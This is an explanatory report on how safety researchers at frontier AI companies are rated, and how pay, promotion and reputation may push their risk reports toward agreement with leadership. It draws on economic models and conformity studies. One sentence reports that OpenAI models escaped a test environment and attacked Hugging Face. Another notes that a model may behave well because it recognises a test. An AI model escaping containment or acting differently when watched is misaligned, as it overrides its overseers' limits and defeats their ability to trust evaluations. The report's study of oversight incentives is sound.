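# Subjective evaluation, career concerns and voiced dissent inside AI safety teams

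## How safety researchers are reviewed, and where their risk assessments meet a decision

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all employ safety researchers. These researchers test whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, whether it deceives the people who run it, and whether the company's protections withstand an attack. Their results inform decisions about whether to continue training a model, let staff use it, or release it to the public. The executives and managers who make those decisions also set the researchers' budgets and decide their promotions.

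Like nearly every employee, safety researchers answer to the people who decide their raises. But their best work is sometimes a reason for the company not to do what its leaders have planned, and those leaders, or people who report to them, then judge whether the work was good. Economists have a term for each half of this problem. Subjective evaluation is a rating of someone's work based on a superior's or colleague's judgement rather than a measured output. Career concerns are the effect on a person's present behaviour of what current and future employers will infer about their ability or type. How much either matters for a given risk report depends on where the report goes and who can act on it.

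### From a test score to a release decision

OpenAI has published the most detail about this process, and its model Astra went through it in the summer of 2026. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the rules for three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route to severe harm.

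OpenAI first runs automated tests on every covered model, having set in advance the scores that would suggest danger. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any observations that affect how to interpret them, and submit it to an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The panel can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean laboratory studies, outside evaluators, or a red team (people who look for failures by attacking the system). The panel does not decide on scores alone, and OpenAI calls the determination a "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats any single test as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a more skilled user may get more out of it.

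By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had already said publicly that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. That day, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it named the preliminary evidence for this as one of two recent developments that pointed to growing risks. After more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

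A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* quotes OpenAI's August statement that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. The Astra result was one cause, but weeks earlier OpenAI models had also escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay each event caused. Still, the hacking tests that OpenAI's researchers score can help delay the company's largest training run.

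Once a model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out the ways severe harm could occur, the protection against each, how well those protections work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions. It has committed to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". All of them go to leadership, which makes the final decision.

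The panel advises leadership, which can overrule it. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recommends that OpenAI abolish that power. Two measures make a casual override somewhat harder. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, requires it to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and of the panel's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.

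The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board sits above leadership. Fortune (2025) reported that the computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired it, and that regulators in California and Delaware had made his oversight a key part of the agreements that let OpenAI adopt a new business structure. Paul Christiano, who according to the OpenAI Foundation led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has since joined the board.

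Parts of this are changing. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. It was still preparing the next version on 18 August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and Astra's Critical rating came two weeks later. On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By 18 November, it was describing separate controls for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If those plans hold, researchers' assessments will inform decisions at several points in a model's life, some of them long before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

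Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues comment on it and are asked to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will do about training and release.

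The report, the comments and the decision go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the management that elects part of the board, only after that. A junior researcher's objection therefore reaches the directors, but normally after two executives have already made the decision. The order changes when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other companies' models create anyway. The board and the Trust must then both explicitly approve the report. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and has a say over who conducts it, as Anthropic noted when it changed the policy. At least 200 employees see the unredacted final text, so if someone slants a finding, colleagues who may know better will be able to read it.

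Less is public about Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from 17 April. According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a designated internal body must approve a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, before any model is broadly deployed. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. The company also has an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of the parent company, Alphabet, and a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Google DeepMind (2025) described as reviewing ethics and safety assessments and following emerging risks. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but calls its governance section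 "thin" and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Who controls the researcher's career

In large technology companies, a manager typically proposes a rating for each employee, and a group of managers then compares and adjusts the ratings in a meeting often called calibration. Promotions and new equity grants tend to depend on the result. Frontier AI companies probably do something similar, but this is an inference from the wider industry, since little is public about how they rate safety staff.

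The safety policies do not explain how safety researchers are reviewed. Anthropic makes eight governance commitments in its policy, some as specific as how many employees may read an unredacted report, but none covers ratings or promotion. OpenAI names the legal entities and boards responsible for managing risk but likewise does not cover ratings or promotion for the people who assess it. An outsider cannot learn from either document how often reviews take place, what the levels are, what each level pays or how equity vests. Neither contains a rule on whether a finding that delayed a launch counts for or against its author.

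The general shape of the pay is less mysterious. Salaries for technical staff are high, and the package usually includes equity, which vests: it becomes the employee's property in instalments, so that someone who leaves early gives up the rest. This gives a researcher two financial reasons to avoid trouble. One is the unvested equity. The other is that the equity already in hand is worth more if the company does well, and a delayed release seldom helps. (Until May 2024 OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise the company.)

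Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports show that it understands this incentive. A reviewing organisation may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their reporting line, the chain of managers who assign, rate and can dismiss them. Reviewers should also not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. An employee who drafts the report would fail most of these tests. This is not a criticism of employees, who know things that no outside reviewer will find in a month, but it means that the first version of every risk assessment comes from people whom the company would disqualify as independent judges of it.

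Leadership controls which teams exist as well as what people are paid. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had dissolved a team it set up in 2024 to promote its stated mission, and had moved the seven employees elsewhere. In the summer of 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that senior staff in separate areas are now responsible for biological and cyber risk, and OpenAI added that the leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Either way, Jain's opinion now presumably matters a good deal to the careers of the people who assess these three risks, the ones OpenAI tracks most closely.

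Whoever allocates computing power also has influence over safety work. Safety experiments and monitoring run on the same scarce chips as everything else, and eWeek reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Someone has to approve that cost and grant access to unreleased models and internal records, without which a researcher at a frontier company can do little that a university researcher could not.

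Leadership would have less discretion if all safety work could be scored clearly, but only some of it can. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, and the ways each group finds can be counted. Its public safety roadmap also has goals the company can tick off, and in April 2026 it reported meeting two of them: launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. But completing a report doesn't show that it is correct. When a test for dangerous abilities finds nothing, the model may be safe or the test may be weak, and a reviewer can't tell which at the time of the performance review. When a warning leads to a delay and no disaster follows, the warning may have prevented a disaster or there may never have been one coming. The work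 of a colleague who makes training 10% cheaper is easier to judge. So a safety researcher's rating depends on somebody's opinion of their judgement, and the people best placed to have an opinion are often those who wanted the launch.

### Warnings, contradicting assessments, and what a researcher can do

Some alarming statements do not put a career at risk. In July 2026 employees of several AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The letter warns about AI in general and does not name a launch that OpenAI should cancel. It is also consistent with the company's own position, since the Future of Life Institute credits OpenAI with having called for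 global institutions that could slow development when needed.

A contradicting assessment opposes a specific decision or a stated view of leadership. Suppose executives have set a release date, and a researcher writes in the Safeguards Report that the protections against misuse fail too often to release the model on that date. If the Safety Advisory Group agrees, it will find the safeguards insufficient, and leadership must then delay, change the terms of release or overrule its own advisers. The Astra rating was costly but does not clearly belong here, since leadership published it and acted on it. Outsiders cannot see whether anyone at the company resisted the finding before that. The distinction matters when judging a company's culture from its public statements, because a company can tolerate many general warnings and still punish contradicting assessments.

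A researcher who has reached such a conclusion can tell someone with power to act, leave, or keep quiet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have channels for raising concerns beyond the researcher's manager. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of noncompliance, offers a choice of recipients, and promises protection from retaliation, meaning any penalty for speaking up, from a lower rating to dismissal. These channels work best for reporting a broken rule. A researcher who thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong answer has no violation to report, and must argue the point in the ordinary review of the draft, under their own name and often with their manager in the discussion.

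Exit means resigning, or moving to work where the question does not come up. It ends the researcher's access to the evidence and usually forfeits unvested equity, though it can also free them to speak. Researchers can speak out before or after they leave, and not all of them leave by choice. Korbak and colleagues wrote their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October 2026, a week after the company dismissed all three of them from its safety and alignment staff. The case is disputed, and in their account, the handling of the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak.

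Silence means knowingly withholding the concern. It is the hardest of the three to detect because it rarely looks like a decision to hide something. A researcher may simply not propose a test, or may change the wording of a draft. A researcher who is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold can write that the tests found no direct evidence of it or that the tests cannot rule it out, and both may be true of the same results. OpenAI has in the past treated models as having crossed the threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, so the choice of wording can decide which safeguards a model gets.

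## Finding where pay, promotion and reputation reward agreement

A researcher choosing between writing "the tests found no direct evidence" and "the tests cannot rule it out" may lean towards whichever the manager expects, without being asked to. Economists have built several models of how ordinary pay and promotion produce this tendency. In most of them, useful information is lost even though the boss wants to know the truth and everyone acts sensibly on what they know.

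### How a manager who wants the truth ends up paying for agreement

*A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) considers a firm that rates its workers subjectively and wants them to work hard. An AI company is in this position when it wants its safety team to find out how dangerous a model is. A researcher can find out more by working harder, but the manager can't see how hard the researcher is working, so the company has to use pay to motivate that effort. Ideally, it would pay for reports that turn out to be true. But if the truth never comes out, or only does so years after bonuses are decided, the manager can only compare the report with their own opinion or the opinions of other researchers.

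If the manager knows anything at all, a careful researcher will on average come closer to the manager's opinion than a careless one, so paying for closeness encourages effort even though that opinion is a poor substitute for the truth. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that walks through the model, explains that the problem is that the same pay scheme also rewards effort spent finding out what the manager thinks.

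A numerical example illustrates the possible size of this effect. Let x be the true risk of a new model, measured relative to the average for models of its kind. Before anyone tests the model, x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher's evidence, s, and the manager's opinion, b, each equal x plus a separate noise term. Every noise term in the example is also normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and independent of everything else. The researcher's pay falls with the squared distance between their report and b.

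If the researcher knows nothing about the manager's opinion, the best guess at it is the same as the best guess at the risk. The evidence is half signal and half noise, so both guesses are 0.5s. The scheme works in this case because the honest report is also the best-paid one.

The researcher may also get a hint, h = b + noise, such as a remark in a meeting. Because the manager knows something about the risk, the hint carries a little information about it, and an honest researcher should use it. The best estimate of x from s and h is 0.4s + 0.2h. But pay depends on b, and the best estimate of b is 0.2s + 0.6h, so a researcher who wants the most money gives the hint three times the weight of the evidence.

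Suppose the evidence is alarming, s = 2, and the hint is reassuring, h = −1:

| What the researcher reports | Formula | Report | Expected squared distance from the manager's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own evidence alone | 0.5s | 1.0 | 2.04 |
| Best pooled estimate of the risk | 0.4s + 0.2h | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| Best-paid report | 0.2s + 0.6h | −0.2 | 0.60 |

Everything the researcher knows, hint included, puts this model above average risk. The best-paid report puts it slightly below.

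This also hurts the manager, even one who knows exactly how the researcher slants reports and corrects for it. The manager's estimate of the risk has an error variance of 0.5 when it rests only on their own opinion. A plain report of the researcher's evidence would reduce that to 0.33. The best-paid report reduces it only to 0.48, a seventh of the improvement, because most of what it contains is the manager's own opinion, slightly distorted. If the hint were exact, the best-paid report would just be b and would contain nothing from the researcher's tests.

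A manager who worried more than the evidence warranted would, for the same reason, get reports that exaggerated the risks. In a frontier AI company the incentive will usually favour reassurance, but only because the people rating staff have usually planned a launch.

A firm can reduce the problem by making pay depend less on the comparison. Prendergast showed that a firm may do best to forgo incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they will then have less reason to work hard. A smaller bonus helps because real people care about being right as well as about money. In the example, a researcher who gave equal weight to pay and accuracy would report 0.2, and the report would move back towards 0.6 as the bonus shrank. A researcher who cared only about money would still report −0.2, since that remains the best-paid report however small the bonus. Safety researchers often took the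 job because they worry about the risks, so weak incentives probably reduce their effort less than they would reduce most workers' effort.

Prendergast also expected that the wish to conform would make decisions more centralised. That would be unfortunate for a safety team, where the most senior people are usually the furthest from the tests.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the conflict between effort and honesty is not inevitable. Under the best possible contract, which they call an integrity contract, the worker works hard and reports honestly. In the example, the company could ask the researcher for two numbers, the evidence (s) and the hint (h), then calculate 0.2s + 0.6h itself and base pay on the result. The researcher would gain nothing by misstating either number, because the slant comes from having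 to combine two pieces of knowledge into one report. In practice, though, it is hard to imagine an appraisal form that asks employees what they think their boss believes.

A reader commenting under *Why Yes Men* raises the more practical objection that the model leaves out the quality of the process behind an estimate. A manager can read the code, ask how many attacks the red team tried, or have a colleague repeat the test. Managers who do this have less need to judge an estimate by whether they agree with it. But much of what matters in a risk report is opinion about what the tests would have missed, and there is much less process behind that opinion to inspect.

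The post argues that the model gets real bosses wrong. In Prendergast's model, a manager should hide their opinion until the reports are in, because a team that knows it has no reason to work. Yet most bosses of yes men make their opinions clear. The post's explanation is that these bosses have bosses too, who see disagreement between a manager and the manager's own team as a sign of incompetence. So the manager, who is also a yes man, makes sure the team knows what to think while appearing to want independent views. At an AI company, a launch date can have the same effect unintentionally, because every researcher can infer from it what leadership expects the tests to find.

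### What one warning does to a reputation

Flat pay doesn't remove the problem, because researchers also care about their future careers. In the economist Bengt Holmström's standard account of career concerns, employers can't see ability directly, so they infer it from performance. Employees therefore try to influence that inference even when no bonus depends on it. The pressure is greatest early in a career, when one result can still change an employer's opinion a lot.

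An employee who wants to look competent may do best to copy others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own private information. This wastes information, but it can be rational for a manager protecting their reputation in the labour market.

The same thing can happen when the view to copy is leadership's. Suppose leadership thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. Half of all researchers are excellent and always judge correctly, the other half do no better than a coin toss, and nobody knows who is which, including the researchers. A researcher whose tests point to danger should now put the chance at 25%, and leadership would want to hear about a change that big. But if researchers generally report what they find, leadership will think that a researcher who reports danger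 has a 17% chance of being excellent, compared with 64% for one who reports that the model is safe. The researcher can't count on being proved right later either, because there is a 75% chance that the alarm is false.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that this kind of herding occurs only when able people's information is correlated, which makes agreeing with others a sign of ability. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the model produces herding even without that correlation, except in degenerate cases.

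Warning of danger can also give a researcher a reputation for having an agenda, even when the warning is right. Suppose 20% of safety researchers always warn, whatever they find, and the rest warn only when they see danger, which is 10% of the time. Leadership can't tell the two kinds apart. Out of 100 researchers, the 20 who always warn and 8 of the other 80 will raise warnings. A single warning therefore raises leadership's estimate of the chance that its author always warns from 20% to 71% (20 of 28).

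Leadership's belief that the author always warns then depends on whether anyone finds out if the danger is real. If the danger is confirmed, the belief returns to 20%, because both kinds of researcher would have warned about it. If the danger turns out not to exist, leadership concludes that the author always warns. If nobody finds out, the belief stays at 71%, and a second warning that also remains unresolved raises it to 96%.

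Many warnings about AI stay unresolved in this way. If the company heeds a warning, the outcome looks the same whether or not the danger was real. Ignoring the warning seldom settles the question either, because a 2% chance of disaster will usually pass without one. Either way, the estimated chance that the warner is someone who always warns stays at 71%. For a colleague who kept quiet, that chance falls to 0%, since someone who always warns would have spoken up.

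Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, worked out the general version. His example is a social scientist who has honestly concluded that affirmative action is a bad policy but is afraid of looking racist. In the model, an adviser with imperfect information speaks to a decision maker, who acts and then learns the truth. They then repeat this with a new question. The adviser either shares the decision maker's goals or always pushes for the same decision.

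Whenever advice carries any information in this model, making the statement that biased advisers prefer lowers an adviser's reputation, even if the statement proves correct. This is harsher than the example above, where a confirmed warning returned the belief that its author always warns to 20%, because Morris's honest adviser sometimes misses things. If honest researchers notice only three real dangers in four, they are slightly less likely to have warned about a confirmed danger than someone who always warns, so the belief ends at 25%.

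The honest adviser in Morris's model wants good decisions, now and later, rather than money, promotion or admiration, and protects their reputation only so that people will listen next time. A safety researcher makes the same calculation when they let a doubtful release pass to save credibility for a more dangerous model. Morris found that when the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, the first round of advice conveys no information. He points out that the loss of information is therefore greatest when it does the least harm, because the present decision is relatively unimportant. That is less reassuring for AI, where the next model will probably be more capable than this one, which gives researchers a reason to wait every time.

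Leadership may still have reason to notice who warns. When decision makers keep track, biased advisers moderate what they say, and some reveal their bias. Morris weighs these two benefits against the harm from honest advisers who keep quiet, and any of the three effects can be the largest. It may be reasonable for leaders to discount a colleague who objects to every launch, but this habit makes it riskier for the next person to raise an honest objection.

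The result also depends on whether advisers can prove what they saw. If they could prove it afterwards, concern for reputation would push them towards the truth. A researcher who has found a way around a safeguard can demonstrate it, so nobody needs to wonder about their motives. But if they think that the test was too easy, or that the model behaved well because it recognised the test, others can't check that judgement in the same way. So these incentives will tend to suppress doubts about the tests before they suppress the tests' results.

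### Favourites, and the meeting that is supposed to catch them

So far the manager has been fair, if fallible. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, dropped that assumption. Their supervisor privately observes how well a worker performs, happens to like or dislike the worker, and submits a rating. Management has some rough information of its own and cuts the supervisor's pay when the rating strays from it. The supervisor's bias then works out as:

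bias = (liking × how strongly the worker's pay depends on the rating) ÷ the penalty for straying

A manager will distort a rating more when more money depends on it, even if their feelings about the employee are the same. Prendergast and Topel cite evidence for this from psychology and from the US Navy, where supervisors adjusted ratings to get the outcomes they wanted. At a frontier AI company, a rating may influence a large grant of equity.

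Being right about a risk doesn't make a researcher likeable, and a manager may like them less if the finding sets back the quarter's plans. There is some laboratory evidence that agreement earns goodwill. In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) found that people dividing up money rewarded those who shared their opinions, though less so when everyone knew that stated opinions could be changed to win favor.

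Checking managers' ratings against what others know, roughly as a rating meeting does, is the obvious defence, but a supervisor who expects a check will try to guess what the checkers believe. In Prendergast and Topel's model, this pulls ratings towards what everyone already expected. If the noise in the supervisor's view of performance varies as much as talent does, the supervisor reports only half of any difference from the expected level. Prendergast and Topel's 1993 working paper lists the creation of yes men among the problems with monitoring supervisors directly.

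A manager may privately think that the researcher who held up a launch did the best work on the team that year. The other managers in the rating meeting have heard about the delay but not much about the work. Giving the researcher a top rating would mean arguing with all of them and risking the manager's own standing. It is easier to choose "meets expectations", and the researcher then gets a lower rating because of the finding, even though no one has retaliated.

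Firms can respond by tying pay less closely to ratings and giving more weight to things a supervisor can't distort, such as seniority. Prendergast and Topel found that firms don't always want to do this. Supervisors enjoy having power over other people's pay, so a firm can offer them that power in place of salary, and in some versions of the model the firm does best to let them have more of it. The paper cites a 1979 survey of 128 firms where workers could take a complaint about a supervisor to senior management. Almost half of the firms had not overturned a single decision in the period studied. The supervisors may all have been right, but an appeal process that never changes a decision gives little protection to a researcher with a bad rating.

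*Favoritism in the Federal Workplace* found that US federal employees who perceive more favouritism are less willing to speak up. This association was stronger for favouritism towards friends than for most other kinds. It is a correlation between perceptions, and someone unhappy at work for another reason might report both more favouritism and less willingness to speak up. The study also found that supervisors and executives see less favouritism than other staff do. It attributes this to their greater knowledge of how the organisation works, but their own conduct is also in question, so a manager's assurance that ratings are fair shouldn't count for much.

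### What happened to stock analysts who disagreed

Outsiders can't test any of this on safety researchers, because AI companies don't publish ratings. Stock analysts, who forecast company earnings for brokerage houses, leave a better record. Databases record every forecast with the analyst's name and the date, and the company later announces its actual earnings. Brokerage houses also have a reason to prefer optimistic forecasts, which help them sell shares and win business from the companies being forecast.

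Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed about 12,000 analysts at some 600 brokerage houses from 1983 to 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked moves to more or less prestigious houses. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones about 62% more likely to move down. But at a given level of accuracy, analysts whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down.

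The pattern was stronger where the employer had more to gain. When an analyst's own house had underwritten a stock (managed its sale to investors), accuracy did less to protect the analyst from a move down, and optimism did more. Accuracy also mattered less in the boom of 1996 to 2000 than in the decade before. Hong and Kubik found similar but smaller effects on which analysts within a house covered the most important stocks.

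Their best-known anecdote is about two analysts of internet companies. Jonathan Cohen used valuation models and would not accept the figures the companies' managers put forward. He left Merrill Lynch, which hired Henry Blodget, a former reporter who was happy to use them. After the stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, the firm gave him the coveted assignment of covering Microsoft.

These are correlations, and optimists may have had other qualities that employers valued, such as good relations with the companies they covered. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, which was larger where the brokerage house had a stake in the stock. Analysts also got a clear right answer every few months, which ought to have favoured honesty, and safety researchers seldom get one. In another respect, the comparison is too harsh on AI companies. A brokerage house profits when investors believe a rosy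 forecast, even a false one, whereas an AI company that believes a false assurance about its own model may suffer the consequences.

Junior analysts had a further reason to avoid bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Hong, Kubik and Solomon, 2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold ones, even when accuracy was the same. Inexperienced analysts accordingly stayed closer to the consensus, were less likely to forecast early, and revised more often. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that boldness becomes more likely with experience, past accuracy and brokerage size.

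If safety teams work the same way, the newest members will be the least likely to depart from the team's view. That would be a pity, since they may have done most of the hands-on testing.

Prendergast's survey of the literature, *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (1999), found plenty of evidence that people respond to pay for performance, but less evidence that firms design contracts as the theory predicts. Little was known at the time about incentives for workers whose output is hard to measure, and safety researchers are an extreme case. The models are best used as a list of things that could be going wrong in a team, and they can't be used to estimate how often any of them does.

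### When disagreement pays

Some people get ahead by disagreeing. Another reader of *Why Yes Men* doubted that yes men were a widespread problem, saying that where they had worked it was more fashionable to disagree with management, partly because engineers like to look cleverer than managers. That is one person's experience, but the type is familiar among researchers. There is also theoretical support. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, reversed Morris's argument and found circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular position for the sake of their reputations.

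Rewarding dissent has drawbacks as well as benefits. A researcher who dissents to look independent is no more informative than one who agrees to look sensible. Either way, listeners learn about the researcher's career plans and less than they should about the model.

Outside job offers are a steadier counterweight. A safety researcher might move to a rival company, a university, a government institute or a nonprofit, and someone with a good offer can more easily risk a poor rating. But a contradicting assessment at an AI company normally stays in a confidential draft, where outside employers can't see it. Analysts' forecasts, by contrast, circulate among investors, and Hong and Kubik describe an annual magazine poll of money managers that can make an analyst's career and in which perceived forecasting skill counts heavily. Outsiders see AI safety researchers' papers, open letters and resignations,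 so outside employers probably reward a researcher who signs a public warning about AI more than one who quietly and correctly objects to a particular launch.

Another audience is the safety community, the loose network of researchers inside and outside the companies who read each other's work and often know each other socially. Many of its members admire people who stand up to their employers, and they tend to suspect the opposite bias, that of the company loyalist who finds every model safe. By Morris's logic, a reassuring report hurts its author's reputation with this audience, so an honest researcher who has concluded that a model is fine may hesitate to say so.

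The pressures from leadership and the safety community may not cancel out. Morris considered a similar case, in which some advisers are biased one way and some the other. If there are only two possible messages, honest advisers can tell the truth. With a finer scale, messages bunch in the middle, which loses information in a different way. A report that finds "moderate concern" and recommends further work will offend neither audience, but it may not help anyone who has to decide.

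Which of these forces wins will differ from team to team, and probably from one manager to the next. Someone with access to a team's drafts, dates and past ratings could look for the following signs that agreement pays:

- Leadership's view is known before the researchers have written down theirs. A fixed launch date counts.
- The person who rates the assessment is also responsible for the launch, or reports to someone who is.
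- Between first draft and final version, risk estimates drift towards what leadership expected, and no new test explains the change. If they move away from it about as often, that is a good sign.
- Junior researchers' estimates sit closer to the team's consensus than senior researchers' estimates do on the same question.
- Nobody goes back to old warnings to mark them right, wrong or still open, so people remember who raised the alarm and forget how it turned out.
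- Researchers talk about saving their credibility for something bigger.
- Two pieces of work were about equally good, one of them was unwelcome, and its author got the lower rating. This is the most direct evidence, but a small team may produce only one or two such pairs in a year.

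## Estimating what employees lose by speaking up

Psychologists and management researchers have studied far more people than any safety team contains, though mostly students, restaurant staff and office workers. Their results aren't enough to estimate what an employee would lose by making one unwelcome risk report, but they help explain which kinds of speaking up tend to lower managers' ratings of employees and why many employees stay silent.

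### How one ally changes a dissenter's behaviour

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated a student among six to eight other young men and asked each in turn to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject, who sat near the end, could speak. People judging without this pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 subjects who faced it accepted the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never gave in, while some gave in on nearly every trial.

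Asch also varied who else was in the room:

| Opposition and support | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- |
| One opponent | 3.6% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| Fifteen opponents | 31.2% |
| A majority, with one truthful partner for the subject | About a quarter of the rate without the partner |
| A majority, with one dissenter who is even more wrong than the majority | 9% |

A unanimous group of three put about as much pressure on the subject as a group of fifteen. A single ally removed most of that pressure, even when the ally was wrong. This is one reason to assign a devil's advocate, although a colleague who is only playing the role may have less effect than one who sincerely disagrees.

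In one version of the experiment, a partner answered correctly for six trials, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When the partner then joined the majority, the subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had support. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. If safety teams behave similarly, a sceptic who quietly drops an objection may discourage the remaining sceptics more than one who takes another job.

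Asch interviewed everybody afterwards. Some of those who gave in had decided that the group must be right. Others thought the disagreement revealed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. All of them underestimated how often they had gone along, so if a manager asks researchers whether they shade their reports, even the honest ones will probably give too reassuring an answer.

Asch's basic result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%, somewhat below Asch's. Their own experiment, with 210 people at the University of Bern, found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also asked political questions, which have no correct answer. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects said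 so too, but only 29% said so when the group said the opposite.

Paying for accuracy may do less to reduce conformity when the right answer is unclear. In an earlier experiment that Franzen and Mader review, a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on difficult ones. The sample was small and results from other studies of incentives differ, but a safety researcher's hardest judgements seem more like the difficult tasks.

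Some conformity in a safety team is also sensible, because a researcher whose colleagues all disagree has to consider that they may know something the researcher doesn't. Asch's subjects had less reason to defer, since they could see the lines clearly. But nobody in Asch's room could affect the subject's career, so the pressure he measured adds to any reward for agreement like the one in Prendergast's yes-men model.

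### What employees keep from their bosses

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees recruited through part-time MBA classes at a large urban university. The interviewees worked in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and several other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they considered important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up in their current organisation.

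Interviewees most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss. Nine people (22.5%) had kept quiet about disagreeing with a company policy or decision, or with their boss's position, the issue closest to a contradicting assessment. Several interviewees could discuss problems with a particular task but not with the organisation more generally. At an AI company, a researcher might report a broken test but not mention that the launch schedule leaves too little time for testing.

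Most interviewees gave more than one reason for their silence:

| Reason | Share of the 40 interviewees |
| --- | --- |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Fear of harming somebody else | 20% |

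The order of the reasons means little, because the top and bottom rows differ by only four people. A company that bans retaliation addresses only one of the five reasons. Being labeled a troublemaker can hurt a career even if no manager decides to punish anyone. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees feared that coworkers would trust a "troublemaker" less and leave them out of discussions, that the work would get harder without cooperation, and that worse work would then justify a worse rating. A safety researcher who depends on other teams for model access and computing time would be quite vulnerable to this.

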